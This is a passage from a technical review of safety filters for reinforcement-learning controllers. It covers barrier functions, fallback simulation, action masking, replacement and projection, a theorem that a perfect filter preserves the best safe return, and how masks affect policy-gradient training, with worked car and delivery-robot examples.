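Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) derive the same boundary in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* for a vehicle whose maximum deceleration is one unit.

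With a gap of 35 metres, V is 25 at 10 m/s and −5 at 20 m/s. The slower car may accelerate, at least for a while. The faster car must not accelerate, but it is already in a dead end and will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s even if it brakes fully. A filter would have had to start braking when the gap was 40 metres.

The table gives the value of V one second later for three possible actions, assuming the car can change its action once a second. A negative value means the action is unsafe.

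| Speed now | Gap now | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Hold speed | Brake at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 35 m | 9.6 | 15 | 25 |
| 12 m/s | 24 m | −8.6 | −2.4 | 9.6 |
| 20 m/s | 45 m | −24.4 | −15 | 5 |
| 20 m/s | 35 m | −34.4 | −25 | −5 |

The second row is the state the car in the first row reaches after accelerating for one second. By then, even holding its speed is unsafe, and only braking is safe.

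The formula for V is simple here because the safest policy is obvious. Usually a computer has to store V on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 entries and six need a trillion. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes reachability analysis as rigorous but requiring too much computation to run in real time for systems with many variables.

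### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A control barrier function avoids computing V. The designer instead supplies a function h that is zero or positive on a set of states the system can remain in, and the filter allows an action only if

$$\dot{h}(s,a) + \alpha\, h(s) \ge 0$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the action, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin h may shrink, but the maximum rate falls as h does, so h never becomes negative. When a proposed action violates the condition, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it. For many physical systems, finding that action is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

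For the car, V itself can serve as h. If a is now the car's acceleration, the condition becomes

$$a \le 5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 10 m/s with a gap of 35 metres, h is 25. If α is 1 per second, the acceleration limit is 7.5 m/s², so the filter lets the car accelerate at 2 m/s². If α is 0.5, the filter cuts the acceleration to 1.25 m/s². If α is 0.2, the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² even though it has 25 metres to spare. A small α makes the filter intervene early and gently, but it also blocks many safe actions. When h reaches zero, the car has to brake fully whatever the value of α.

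Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The gap d, for example, is unsuitable even though it is positive until the car hits the obstacle, because the condition becomes −v + αd ≥ 0, which doesn't contain the acceleration. With α at 1, this condition is satisfied at 20 m/s and 35 metres, so the filter would let the car accelerate although it can no longer stop in time.

Engineers can compute valid functions automatically for some systems, though Hobbs and colleagues rate the effort as moderate to high. They also warn that the resulting safe sets can be much smaller than the largest possible one, in which case the filter blocks the system from entering states that are actually safe.

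### Simulating the fallback policy

Another approach needs no formula for the safe set. The designer chooses a fallback policy, such as braking to a halt, and a small set of states S₀ in which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as being parked off the road. Before accepting an action, the filter simulates what would happen if the fallback took over afterwards. If φ_t(s) is the state after following the fallback for time t, and C is the set of states that are not failures, then s passes the test if

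$$\varphi_t(s) \in C \ \text{ for all } t \in [0,T] \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi_T(s) \in S_0$$

With the second condition, a finite simulation is enough to guarantee safety for all time, because the fallback can keep the system safe once it has reached S₀.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a filter of this kind. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, and compares it with a map of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did not need a model of the pilot's intentions, and the same design can supervise a learning agent.

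A fallback that is weaker than necessary makes the filter block safe actions. For the car, full braking is the safest policy available, so the simulation gives the same safe set as reachability analysis. But a designer might choose a fallback that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² for passengers' comfort. After accelerating for a second from 10 m/s with a gap of 35 metres, the car would then need 28.8 metres to stop and would have only 24. The filter would therefore block acceleration, even though the car could stop in time with full braking.

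Model predictive shielding runs the test for one switching time. It simulates the agent's controller until the next update and the fallback after that, and applies the fallback if the test fails. Gatekeeper, a newer method, also tries later switching times and lets the agent's controller continue if any of them passes. The backup control barrier function computes the margin along the simulated fallback path and applies the barrier condition to that margin, so it can adjust an action slightly instead of replacing it.

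The filter can also search for an escape route instead of following a fixed fallback. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, did this for a miniature racing car. At each step, their filter looks for a sequence of N controls u₀, u₁ and so on that solves

$$\min \ \lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } x_i \in C \text{ at every step and } x_N \in S_0$$

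where x_i is the predicted state after i steps, and the controls must be within the car's limits. If the proposed control is safe, the solution leaves it unchanged. A longer look-ahead or a larger S₀ makes the filter more permissive. Memory and processing power limited the look-ahead, so Tearle and colleagues computed a larger S₀ in advance.

All these methods depend on the accuracy of the simulation. Hobbs and colleagues point out that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated path gets longer. A program also checks the path only at separate moments, so it could miss a brief collision between them. But simulation adapts easily to changes in the surroundings, since the designer only has to update the model rather than compute a new safe set.

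### How much the filters block and what they cost

With an accurate model, reachability analysis blocks only the actions it has to, apart from errors due to the grid, but most of its computation has to be done before the system is in use. A barrier function that is already known takes little computation to apply, and how much it blocks depends on h and α. Simulation needs little preparation, but the filter has to repeat it while the system is running.

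Kim and colleagues compared the three fallback-based methods in two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to travel along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at 3 m/s. The fallback was to drive into a pocket in the side wall and stay there, or to stay near the goal after reaching it. In the second task, a car on a five-lane road had a clear lane ahead, and the fallback was to change to a lane further over. The results are averages over five runs with random starting conditions.

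| Task | Method | Time the filter left the controller alone | Reached the goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.33 ms |
| Corridor | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.31 ms |
| Corridor | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.86 ms |
| Road | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | yes | 27.90 ms |
| Road | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.64 ms |
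| Road | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.63 ms |

In the corridor, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never finished. They checked whether the robot could retreat almost immediately, while gatekeeper could also detect when continuing for several more seconds would bring the robot to a place where the fallback was safe again. On the road, the other two filters made the car change lanes although its own lane was clear.

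Kim and colleagues prove part of this advantage by showing that gatekeeper leaves the controller's action unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, provided that gatekeeper's search includes the next update time. A similar result holds for the backup barrier function, except at the edge of the region where that filter is inactive. Testing the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the corridor to 1.30 ms without changing its behaviour.

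The size of the advantage is less certain, because Dimitra Panagou, one of the paper's authors, helped to develop gatekeeper, and both tasks reward looking further ahead. With a short search horizon or widely spaced switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding. It also has to predict what the agent's own controller will do for several seconds, whereas model predictive shielding has to predict this only until the next update. The longer prediction is harder when the agent is still exploring and takes some actions at random.

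## Enforcing the restriction without losing the best safe policy

Once a designer has identified the safe actions in each state, the control software must block the others. It can mask the unsafe actions, replace them, or project them onto safe ones. If the safe action sets are correct, all three methods prevent failure. They differ in what the software must compute and in what the agent does instead of the unsafe action.

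### Masking, replacement and projection

A mask removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If the actions form a short list, it then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

Here A_safe(s) is the set of safe actions in state s. A Q-learning agent has no probabilities to rescale, so it takes the maximum over only the safe actions, both when it acts and when it updates its estimates.

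In replacement, the software checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, substitutes either a random safe action or the action of a fallback policy. Projection makes the same check but substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose, as the barrier-function filter and the racing-car filter in the previous section do.

Suppose that, early in training, the delivery robot at the Ledge would have a 10 per cent chance of waiting, a 20 per cent chance of going slow, a 60 per cent chance of going fast and a 10 per cent chance of turning. Going fast and turning are unsafe there. The table shows what the robot does under each method.

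| Method | wait | slow |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 33% | 67% |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 45% | 55% |
| Replacement by a fallback that waits | 80% | 20% |
| Projection | 20% | 80% |

The last row depends on which action the designer treats as nearest to turning. Waiting, going slow and going fast have a natural order by speed, so going fast projects onto going slow, but turning has no obvious place in that order. The table assumes that the designer chooses waiting. At the Crossing, all the methods make the robot go fast, because that is its only safe action.

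Masking requires computing the whole set of safe actions before the agent chooses. When the actions form a list, the software usually checks each one, so the work grows in proportion to the list's length. Masking therefore suits agents with a few distinct actions. Replacement only requires checking the proposed action and having one safe action in reserve, so it is the practical choice when there is no time to compute the whole set.

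Projection needs a measure of distance and a program that finds the nearest safe action at every step. It suits machines with continuous controls, especially if engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive controller. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) found that small numerical errors could leave the program without a solution, so a projection filter also needs a fallback.

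The car from the previous section shows how much the choice can matter. At 10 m/s and 35 metres from the obstacle, one of the barrier functions limited its acceleration to 1.25 m/s². If the agent proposes 2 m/s², projection reduces this to 1.25 m/s². Replacement, with full braking as the fallback, makes the car brake at 5 m/s². It would brake just as hard if the agent had exceeded the limit only slightly.

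### Masks for continuous actions

The car can choose any acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s², so a mask can't check every option individually. Krasowski and colleagues proposed rescaling the whole range of actions to fit the safe range. Their method requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, a condition that real safe sets often don't meet.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended the idea to convex sets, meaning sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points. Their ray mask moves each action towards the centre c of the safe set:

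$$a_{\text{safe}} = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(a)}{\lambda(a)}\,(a - c)$$

where λ_safe(a) and λ(a) are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full range. For the car, the safe range runs from −5 to 1.25, so its centre is −1.875. A choice of 2 becomes 1.25, and a choice of 0 becomes about −0.36. The mask therefore alters some choices that were already safe, but the agent can still reach every safe acceleration by choosing a different number.

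Stolz and colleagues tested two other masks. With the generator mask, the agent chooses a point in a box, and a linear map turns the box into the safe set. The distributional mask cuts off the part of the agent's probability distribution that lies outside the safe set and uses a random walk to draw actions from the rest.

In some ordinary situations, the safe actions don't form a convex set. If a car can safely swerve left or right around an obstacle, any convex set that contains both swerves also contains driving straight into it. The designer then has to choose a side or use another method. Projection may not identify a single nearest safe action either, because the two swerves may be equally close to driving straight ahead.

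### Comparing the methods

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, hover at a set point while random disturbances pushed it. To keep the second task simple, they let the drone move only in a vertical plane. All three methods used the same safe set, which the researchers had computed in advance.

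They trained each version ten times with each of five learning algorithms. On the pendulum, most versions ended up performing about equally well. The table gives the average reward on the quadrotor task after 200,000 training steps, with no penalty for proposing unsafe actions. Values closer to zero are better.

| Learning algorithm | Actions | Masking | Replacement (random safe action) | Projection |
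|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation | continuous | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| Proximal policy optimisation | list | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| TD3 | continuous | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Deep Q-network | list | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

With a fifth algorithm, soft actor-critic, replacement scored −0.15 and projection −0.20. Replacement was best on average, but projection did better with one algorithm and masking did better with another. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation in the results.

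The substitute action mattered as much as the method. Using a fallback controller instead of a random safe action improved the replacement score in the first row from −0.39 to −0.27, but worsened it in the second row from −0.13 to −0.34.

None of the restricted agents broke the safety limits. The unrestricted agents with continuous actions had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent and scored between −0.86 and −0.90. But unrestricted proximal policy optimisation choosing from a list of actions learned to fly without violations and scored −0.11, slightly better than the same algorithm under any of the three methods in the table.

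Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection gave weak results because the nearest safe action usually lies on the edge of the safe set, and taking it often leaves few safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent may have almost no safe actions left to choose from.

Stolz and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation to compare their continuous masks against action replacement. On a task of steering a point around an obstacle to a goal, the generator mask earned an average return of 18.6, the ray mask −20.5 and replacement −60.2. On two quadrotor tasks, masking and replacement performed about equally.

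In a fourth task, a simulated walking robot had to stay within a power limit that was the same in every state. The robot earned a reward of about 1,940 with the ray mask and 235 with replacement. More than 92 per cent of its possible actions exceeded the limit, so replacement probably turned most of its early choices into random ones.

On the walking task, training took 2.7 times as long with the ray mask as with no restriction, 2.5 times with replacement and 1.6 times with the generator mask. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so Stolz and colleagues left it out of that test.

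### A filter that costs nothing in the limit

These benchmarks measure how well particular agents did after a fixed amount of training, so they don't show whether a restriction lowers the best return an agent could eventually reach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal filter leaves the best safe return unchanged.

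Let W be the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, as in the previous section. A perfect filter is a function φ that takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to carry out. In every state s in W, it satisfies two conditions:

$$\varphi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \varphi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

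In words, the filter always returns a safe action, and it never changes an action that was already safe. Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. The result is a new Markov decision process, the filtered process, whose states are those in W and whose transition probabilities and rewards are

$$P_\varphi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \varphi(s,a)), \qquad r_\varphi(s,a) = r(s, \varphi(s,a))$$

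If the delivery robot's filter replaces unsafe actions at the Ledge with waiting, the filtered process looks like this:

| State | wait | slow | fast | turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | Ledge, 0 | Crossing, 0 | Ledge, 0 | Ledge, 0 |
| Crossing | Goal, 10 | Goal, 10 | Goal, 10 | Goal, 10 |

The Ramp has disappeared because it is a dead end, and no action leads to Failure any more.

The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

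- The set W is not empty, and the designer has a perfect filter for it that doesn't change over time. This means knowing the largest safe set exactly.
- Every training run starts in W.
- The transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time.
- The rewards are bounded.

Under these assumptions, the agent stays safe throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that reliably converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on the filtered one, as long as its other requirements, such as trying every action often enough, still hold.

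Let V_safe(s) be the best return from s among safe policies in the original process, and V_φ(s) the best return from s among all policies in the filtered process. The main result is that the two are equal, which one can prove by showing that each is at least as large as the other.

A safe policy chooses only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged. The policy therefore earns the same return in the filtered process as in the original one, so V_φ(s) is at least V_safe(s). Conversely, any policy combined with the filter takes only safe actions. The combination is a safe policy in the original process and earns the same return there, so V_φ(s) can't exceed V_safe(s).

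Oh and colleagues reach the same conclusion through Bellman's equation. As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, so for any value function V

$$\max_{a \in A}\Big\{ r_\varphi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\varphi(s' \mid s,a)V(s') \Big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)V(s') \Big\}$$

The two problems therefore have the same Bellman equation. Because γ is less than one, that equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are the same.

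The result also covers nearly optimal policies. If a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process, the policy and filter together are safe and come within ε of the best safe return. For the robot, the best return from the Ledge is 9 in both processes.

The guarantee applies to the policy and the filter together. In the filtered process, a robot that chooses to wait at the Crossing earns the same 10 as one that chooses to go fast, because the filter makes it go fast anyway. If the designer removed the filter after training, the robot would wait and the train would hit it. Oh and colleagues therefore require the same filter in training and in use.

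The choice of substitute doesn't affect the best return. If the filter replaced unsafe actions at the Ledge with going slow instead of waiting, the best return would still be 9. An exact mask gives the same best return, because it lets the agent choose any safe action and no others.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, had proved that the best achievable value under projection is the same whether the designer treats the projection as part of the environment or builds it into the policy. Their result takes the safe action sets as given, so it doesn't show whether those sets are large enough to allow the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues address this by requiring the largest safe set.

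### Testing the theorem on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. The agent was the Car, which steers by driving its two front wheels at different speeds. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing the surrounding walls. In the Circle task, it received more reward for driving fast and close to a circular track, and again had to avoid crossing the walls.

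The Car's observations consist of 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many for an exact computation of the safe set. Oh and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state is, together with a fallback policy. They built two filters from these:

- The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate to decide whether to accept a proposed action.
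- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It accepts the action if the car can come almost to a stop without a violation.

They trained agents with soft actor-critic under each filter and compared them with two agents that had no filter. One also used soft actor-critic, but each episode ended at the first violation, so the agent lost all later rewards in that episode. The other used constrained policy optimization, which tries to keep the expected cost of violations below a limit. They trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps on the Goal task and 150,000 on the Circle task.

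| Method | Violations in training | Return, Goal | Return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | none | about equal to soft actor-critic | highest |
| Value-based filter | some, but fewer than without a filter | about equal to soft actor-critic | about equal to soft actor-critic |
| Soft actor-critic, no filter | many | comparison level | comparison level |
| Constrained policy optimization, no filter | many | much lower | close to nothing |

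When Oh and colleagues trained constrained policy optimization for longer, it caught up with the other methods on the Goal task. On the Circle task, it matched unfiltered soft actor-critic but still performed worse than the rollout-based filter.

The rollout-based filter probably did better than no filter on the Circle task because it sped up learning. Driving fast near the walls earns a high reward but often ends in a violation, and the filter kept the agent from wasting its training on such attempts. In the Goal task, the direct route was often clear, so the filter had less to prevent. The theorem doesn't explain the advantage on Circle, because an unfiltered agent can also follow any safe policy, so its best possible return is at least as high.

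The comparison also leaves out the work of building the filters. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps, 20 times as many as they allowed for the Goal task. A designer can reuse a filter for other tasks, but only while the machine's behaviour and the failure states stay the same. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the best results, which may slightly overstate its performance.

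### Does filtering cost performance?

Before this theorem, many researchers thought a strict filter would slow learning and limit the agent's final performance. Oh and colleagues cite several papers that take this view, along with studies in which an agent that had no information about its filter kept proposing the same unsafe action. The filter kept overriding it, and the machine swung back and forth between the agent's choice and the filter's.

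They reply that the loss comes from filters that block too much, or from agents that never trained with the filter they use, and isn't inherent in filtering. Krasowski and colleagues had similarly warned that overcautious safety checks could leave a car standing at the side of the road forever.

Later experiments support the point about over-blocking. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared filters for a planner that works from camera images. Each filter estimated safety from a compressed summary of the image. Two blocked many safe actions and kept the planner from reaching most of its goals. A third, which used a summary trained specifically for safety, prevented most collisions and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter. The test covered only one environment.

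*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same pattern when training a cart to balance a pole and reach a goal. With one term removed from its training objective, the filter still worked but was more restrictive, and the cart performed worse.

There is also some evidence that training with the filter reduces overrides. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that robots in a simulated touchdown game learned strategies that avoided unnecessary interventions when they trained with the same filter they would use afterwards.

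To see how far the reply goes, it helps to split the total loss into three parts. Let V_free be the best return with no safety requirement, V_filter the best return under the filter actually in use, and V_trained the return of the trained agent with that filter. If the filter prevents all failures, then

$$V_{\text{free}} - V_{\text{trained}} = \underbrace{(V_{\text{free}} - V_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{safety requirement}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{safe}} - V_{\text{filter}})}_{\text{over-blocking}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{filter}} - V_{\text{trained}})}_{\text{imperfect training}}$$

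A perfect filter reduces only the over-blocking loss to zero.

Even a perfect filter does not remove the loss from the safety requirement itself, which for the robot is the difference between 12 and 9. A company could therefore see its robots' earnings fall after installing one. The designer accepted that loss by forbidding failure, and no other way of meeting the requirement would avoid it.

If the filter also blocks going fast at the Crossing, it is no longer perfect and the theorem doesn't apply. The robot can then stay safe only by waiting at the Ledge, as under the global ban on going fast, so over-blocking loses the full 9. If the filter doesn't also block going slow at the Ledge, it will let the robot drive to the Crossing and then stop it from escaping the train.

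Over-blocking doesn't always lower the best safe return, however. A filter that makes the robot go slow whenever it proposes to wait at the Ledge blocks a safe action, but the best return is still 9. As with global bans, a filter that prevents all failures preserves the best safe return as long as it leaves at least one optimal safe policy unchanged. A perfect filter is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The number of blocked safe actions doesn't by itself measure how much return the agent has lost.

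The theorem describes the best policy, but a training run may never find it, and the resulting loss can be large. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained ten agents to balance a pole on a cart with a filter built into the environment. Four of them never learned the task and earned returns between 8 and 32, while the other six averaged about 136. In one of the failed runs, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action, so the agent had little to learn from.

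Few designers of complex machines will have a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues note that the exact computation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, so they trained a network instead. *FAITH* (2026), which also trains agents through a learned filter, includes a similar optimality result but warns that the result is not a guarantee for the deployed controller, because the filter is only approximate. Such a filter can block safe actions in some states and allow unsafe ones in others.

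## Training an agent under a restriction

A restriction also changes what the agent learns, because a mask or filter prevents it from observing what some actions do. Oh and colleagues proved that an agent can still achieve the best safe return under a perfect filter, but whether it learns to do so in a given training run depends on how the learning algorithm handles blocked actions.

### What a mask does to the gradient

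A policy network usually gives each action a a score z_a(s), known as a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}}$$

A policy-gradient algorithm then adjusts the scores. If the agent takes action a and earns return G, the score of each action b changes in proportion to

$$G\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=b] - \pi(b \mid s)\big)$$

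where the term 1[a=b] is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. A positive return therefore raises the score of the action taken and lowers the rest.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through an example with four equally scored actions and a return of 1. The mask blocks action 3 by replacing its score with a huge negative number.

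| | Action 1 (taken) | Action 2 | Action 3 (blocked) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, no mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability, mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient, mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Besides rescaling the probabilities, the mask sets the gradient with respect to the blocked action's score to zero. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting gradient is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies.

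The software has to use the masked probabilities both to choose the action and to compute the gradient. Huang and Ontañón also tested a version that chose actions from the masked probabilities but computed the gradient from the unmasked ones. It often reached a good return, but its policy changed far more between updates than the correct version's did. On the largest map they tested, it needed 49 per cent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 per cent for the correct version.

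*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out a side effect of the zero gradient. Training lowers the network's score for a permitted action that turns out badly, but not for a blocked action. The trained network may therefore give a higher score to a blocked action that would wreck the machine than to a permitted one that only wastes time.

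### Losing an action before it is needed

Without a mask, the agent has to learn which actions work in which states, and it can wrongly apply what it learns in one state to another. On a longer route, for example, the delivery robot might pass dozens of ledges before its first crossing. It learns not to go fast at ledges because failure brings a heavy penalty. If the network represents the crossing much like the ledges, the same updates also make the robot less likely to go fast at the crossing, where only speed prevents failure.

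Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) call this valid action suppression and prove a bound on it in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They assume that the score of action a in state s is z_a(s) = φ(s)·w_a. The vector φ(s) describes the state, like the activations in a network's last hidden layer, and w_a holds the weights for action a. These weights are the same in every state, so an update made in one state changes the action's score in others.

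Let s* be a state where action a is valid but which the agent hasn't visited yet, and suppose a has been invalid everywhere so far. The theorem has two conditions:

- In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid action by some margin.
- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that φ(s*) has a positive inner product with a weighted average of their features.

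The weights in that average depend on the advantage A(s, a), which is the action's value minus the policy's average value in that state. One training step with learning rate η lowers the score of a at s* by

$$\kappa = \eta\, \varphi(s^*) \cdot \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi(a \mid s)\,|A(s,a)|\,\varphi(s)\big]$$

If all n actions start out equally likely and K is the sum of these reductions, then by the time the agent first reaches s*

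$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

The proof uses the fact that the expected changes to the scores in any state add up to zero. If one score falls, others rise, and because the exponential function is convex, the denominator of the softmax can't drop below its starting level. The probability of action a is then at most e^(−K)/n. With K at 5.5, this bound is about 0.0001 for 43 actions and 0.001 for four, so a robot with four actions would go fast on at most about one in a thousand visits to the crossing.

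The first condition is slightly too weak for the proof. The gradient lowers an action's score when the action is worse than the policy's current average, and an action can be worse than the best valid one but still better than average. For example, if most valid actions do harm, an invalid action that does nothing is better than average, and its probability rises. The proof works if the condition requires the invalid action to be worse than the average.

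The problem doesn't arise in a small table of states because the second condition isn't met. A table stores separate numbers for the Ledge and the Crossing, so learning about one doesn't change the numbers for the other.

Designers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. Zabounidis and colleagues show that a bonus with weight β keeps the probability from falling below

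$$\exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

This guarantee is of little help in practice. With the robot's largest reward of 12, a discount factor of 0.9 and the common setting β = 0.01, the guaranteed minimum probability is e^(−12,000). The actual probability may stay much higher, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. A larger bonus raises the minimum but also makes the agent behave more randomly everywhere.

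### How much the suppression matters

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which usually only five to eight are valid at once. To reach the next floor of the dungeon, the agent must use the "descend" action, which works only on a ladder leading down and after the agent has killed eight monsters on the current floor. Invalid actions do nothing and carry no penalty.

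Without a mask, the probability that the agent descended when it could fell from 0.023, or 1 in 43, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. This drop corresponds to a K of about 5.5. In MiniHack Corridor-5, a set of rooms joined by corridors, the probability that the agent opened a door when standing next to one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

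In Craftax, the probability fell even though invalid moves only wasted time and carried no penalty. A penalty would make the advantage more negative, so K would probably grow faster.

The agents did recover once they had reached ladders often enough by chance to relearn the value of descending. The table gives the final average return on Craftax for three network designs, each trained four times for a billion steps. Two columns are for agents trained with an added classifier, explained below the table.

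| Network | No mask | Mask | Mask and classifier | Mask in training, true mask removed | Mask and classifier, true mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | −0.9 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | −0.9 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid (largest) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | −0.9 | 43.2 |

The mask improved the final return by 13 per cent for the feedforward network and by 4 per cent for the other two. On a simpler version of the game, the hybrid network did no better with the mask than without it. In these tests, suppression mostly delayed learning, but the delay was long. The probability of descending stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million frames. A physical robot taking ten steps a second would need almost four months to collect that much experience.

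The −0.9 in the fifth column is a much larger effect. In Craftax, each lost health point subtracts 0.1 from the reward and each achievement adds at least 1, so the agents were dying with almost nothing achieved. They had never had to learn when an action is valid, because the mask had always removed the invalid ones. In a masked agent, the network's features for states where descending is valid had a correlation of about 0.8 with its features for states where it isn't.

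To address this, Zabounidis and colleagues add a classifier that predicts, from the same features, whether each action is valid. During training, the true mask still restricts the agent's choices and also provides the classifier's training labels. Training the classifier pushes the network to represent the two kinds of state differently, and the correlation falls to about 0.4. At deployment, the classifier's predictions can replace the mask.

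The training gives more weight to errors that would change the policy most. The hybrid network scored 43.2 on predicted masks with this weighting, compared with 21.2 with a standard loss that ignored the effect on the policy.

The classifier also seemed to help while the true mask was still in place, but only in the hybrid network, one of the three tested, where the return rose from 45.6 to 48.8. In a separate test, an agent trained with a classifier but no mask caught up with the masked agents by 400 million frames, and its predictions were just as accurate, so training with a mask did not improve the classifier.

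That accuracy was 99 per cent, which is enough for Craftax but not for a safety filter. With 43 actions, a 1 per cent error rate means an average of one wrong entry in every two or three states. A wrong entry usually wastes a turn in the game, but in a machine it could allow an action that destroys the machine.

### Learning from a refusal

The classifier needs the correct label for every action in each training state, but a robot with a built-in safety controller may learn only that the controller blocked the action the robot just tried. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, show that ordinary Q-learning makes very little use of this feedback.

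If a refused action leaves the agent where it was with no reward, Q-learning updates its value towards

$$Q(s, a_{\text{refused}}) = \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

A refused action therefore has almost the same value as the best one. At the Ledge, with the discount factor raised to a more typical 0.99, going slow is worth 9.9 and a refused attempt to go fast is worth 9.8. While its estimates are still noisy, the agent can't reliably tell the two apart, so it keeps proposing refused actions that leave it in the same state.

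Seurin and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes each refused action's value below that of every valid action by a margin m:

$$Q(s, a_{\text{refused}}) \le \min_{a \text{ valid}} Q(s,a) - m$$

A second network learns which actions are valid from the refusals and acceptances the agent has received so far. In one test, the agent had to leave a maze where the colour of the room decided which three of 15 actions worked. Ordinary deep Q-learning reached the exit only about 20 per cent of the time, often because it mastered one room and then kept repeating refused actions in the next. With the extra term, the agent proposed fewer invalid actions and learned much better routes. In a text adventure with 46 commands, ordinary deep Q-learning solved the game in about half the runs, and the extra term again helped.

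In both tests, the filter was right every time it blocked an action. If a faulty filter blocked the robot from going fast at the Crossing, this method would teach the robot to avoid its only safe action. The robot would keep avoiding that action after the filter was corrected, unless it was trained further.

### When many proposals lead to one action

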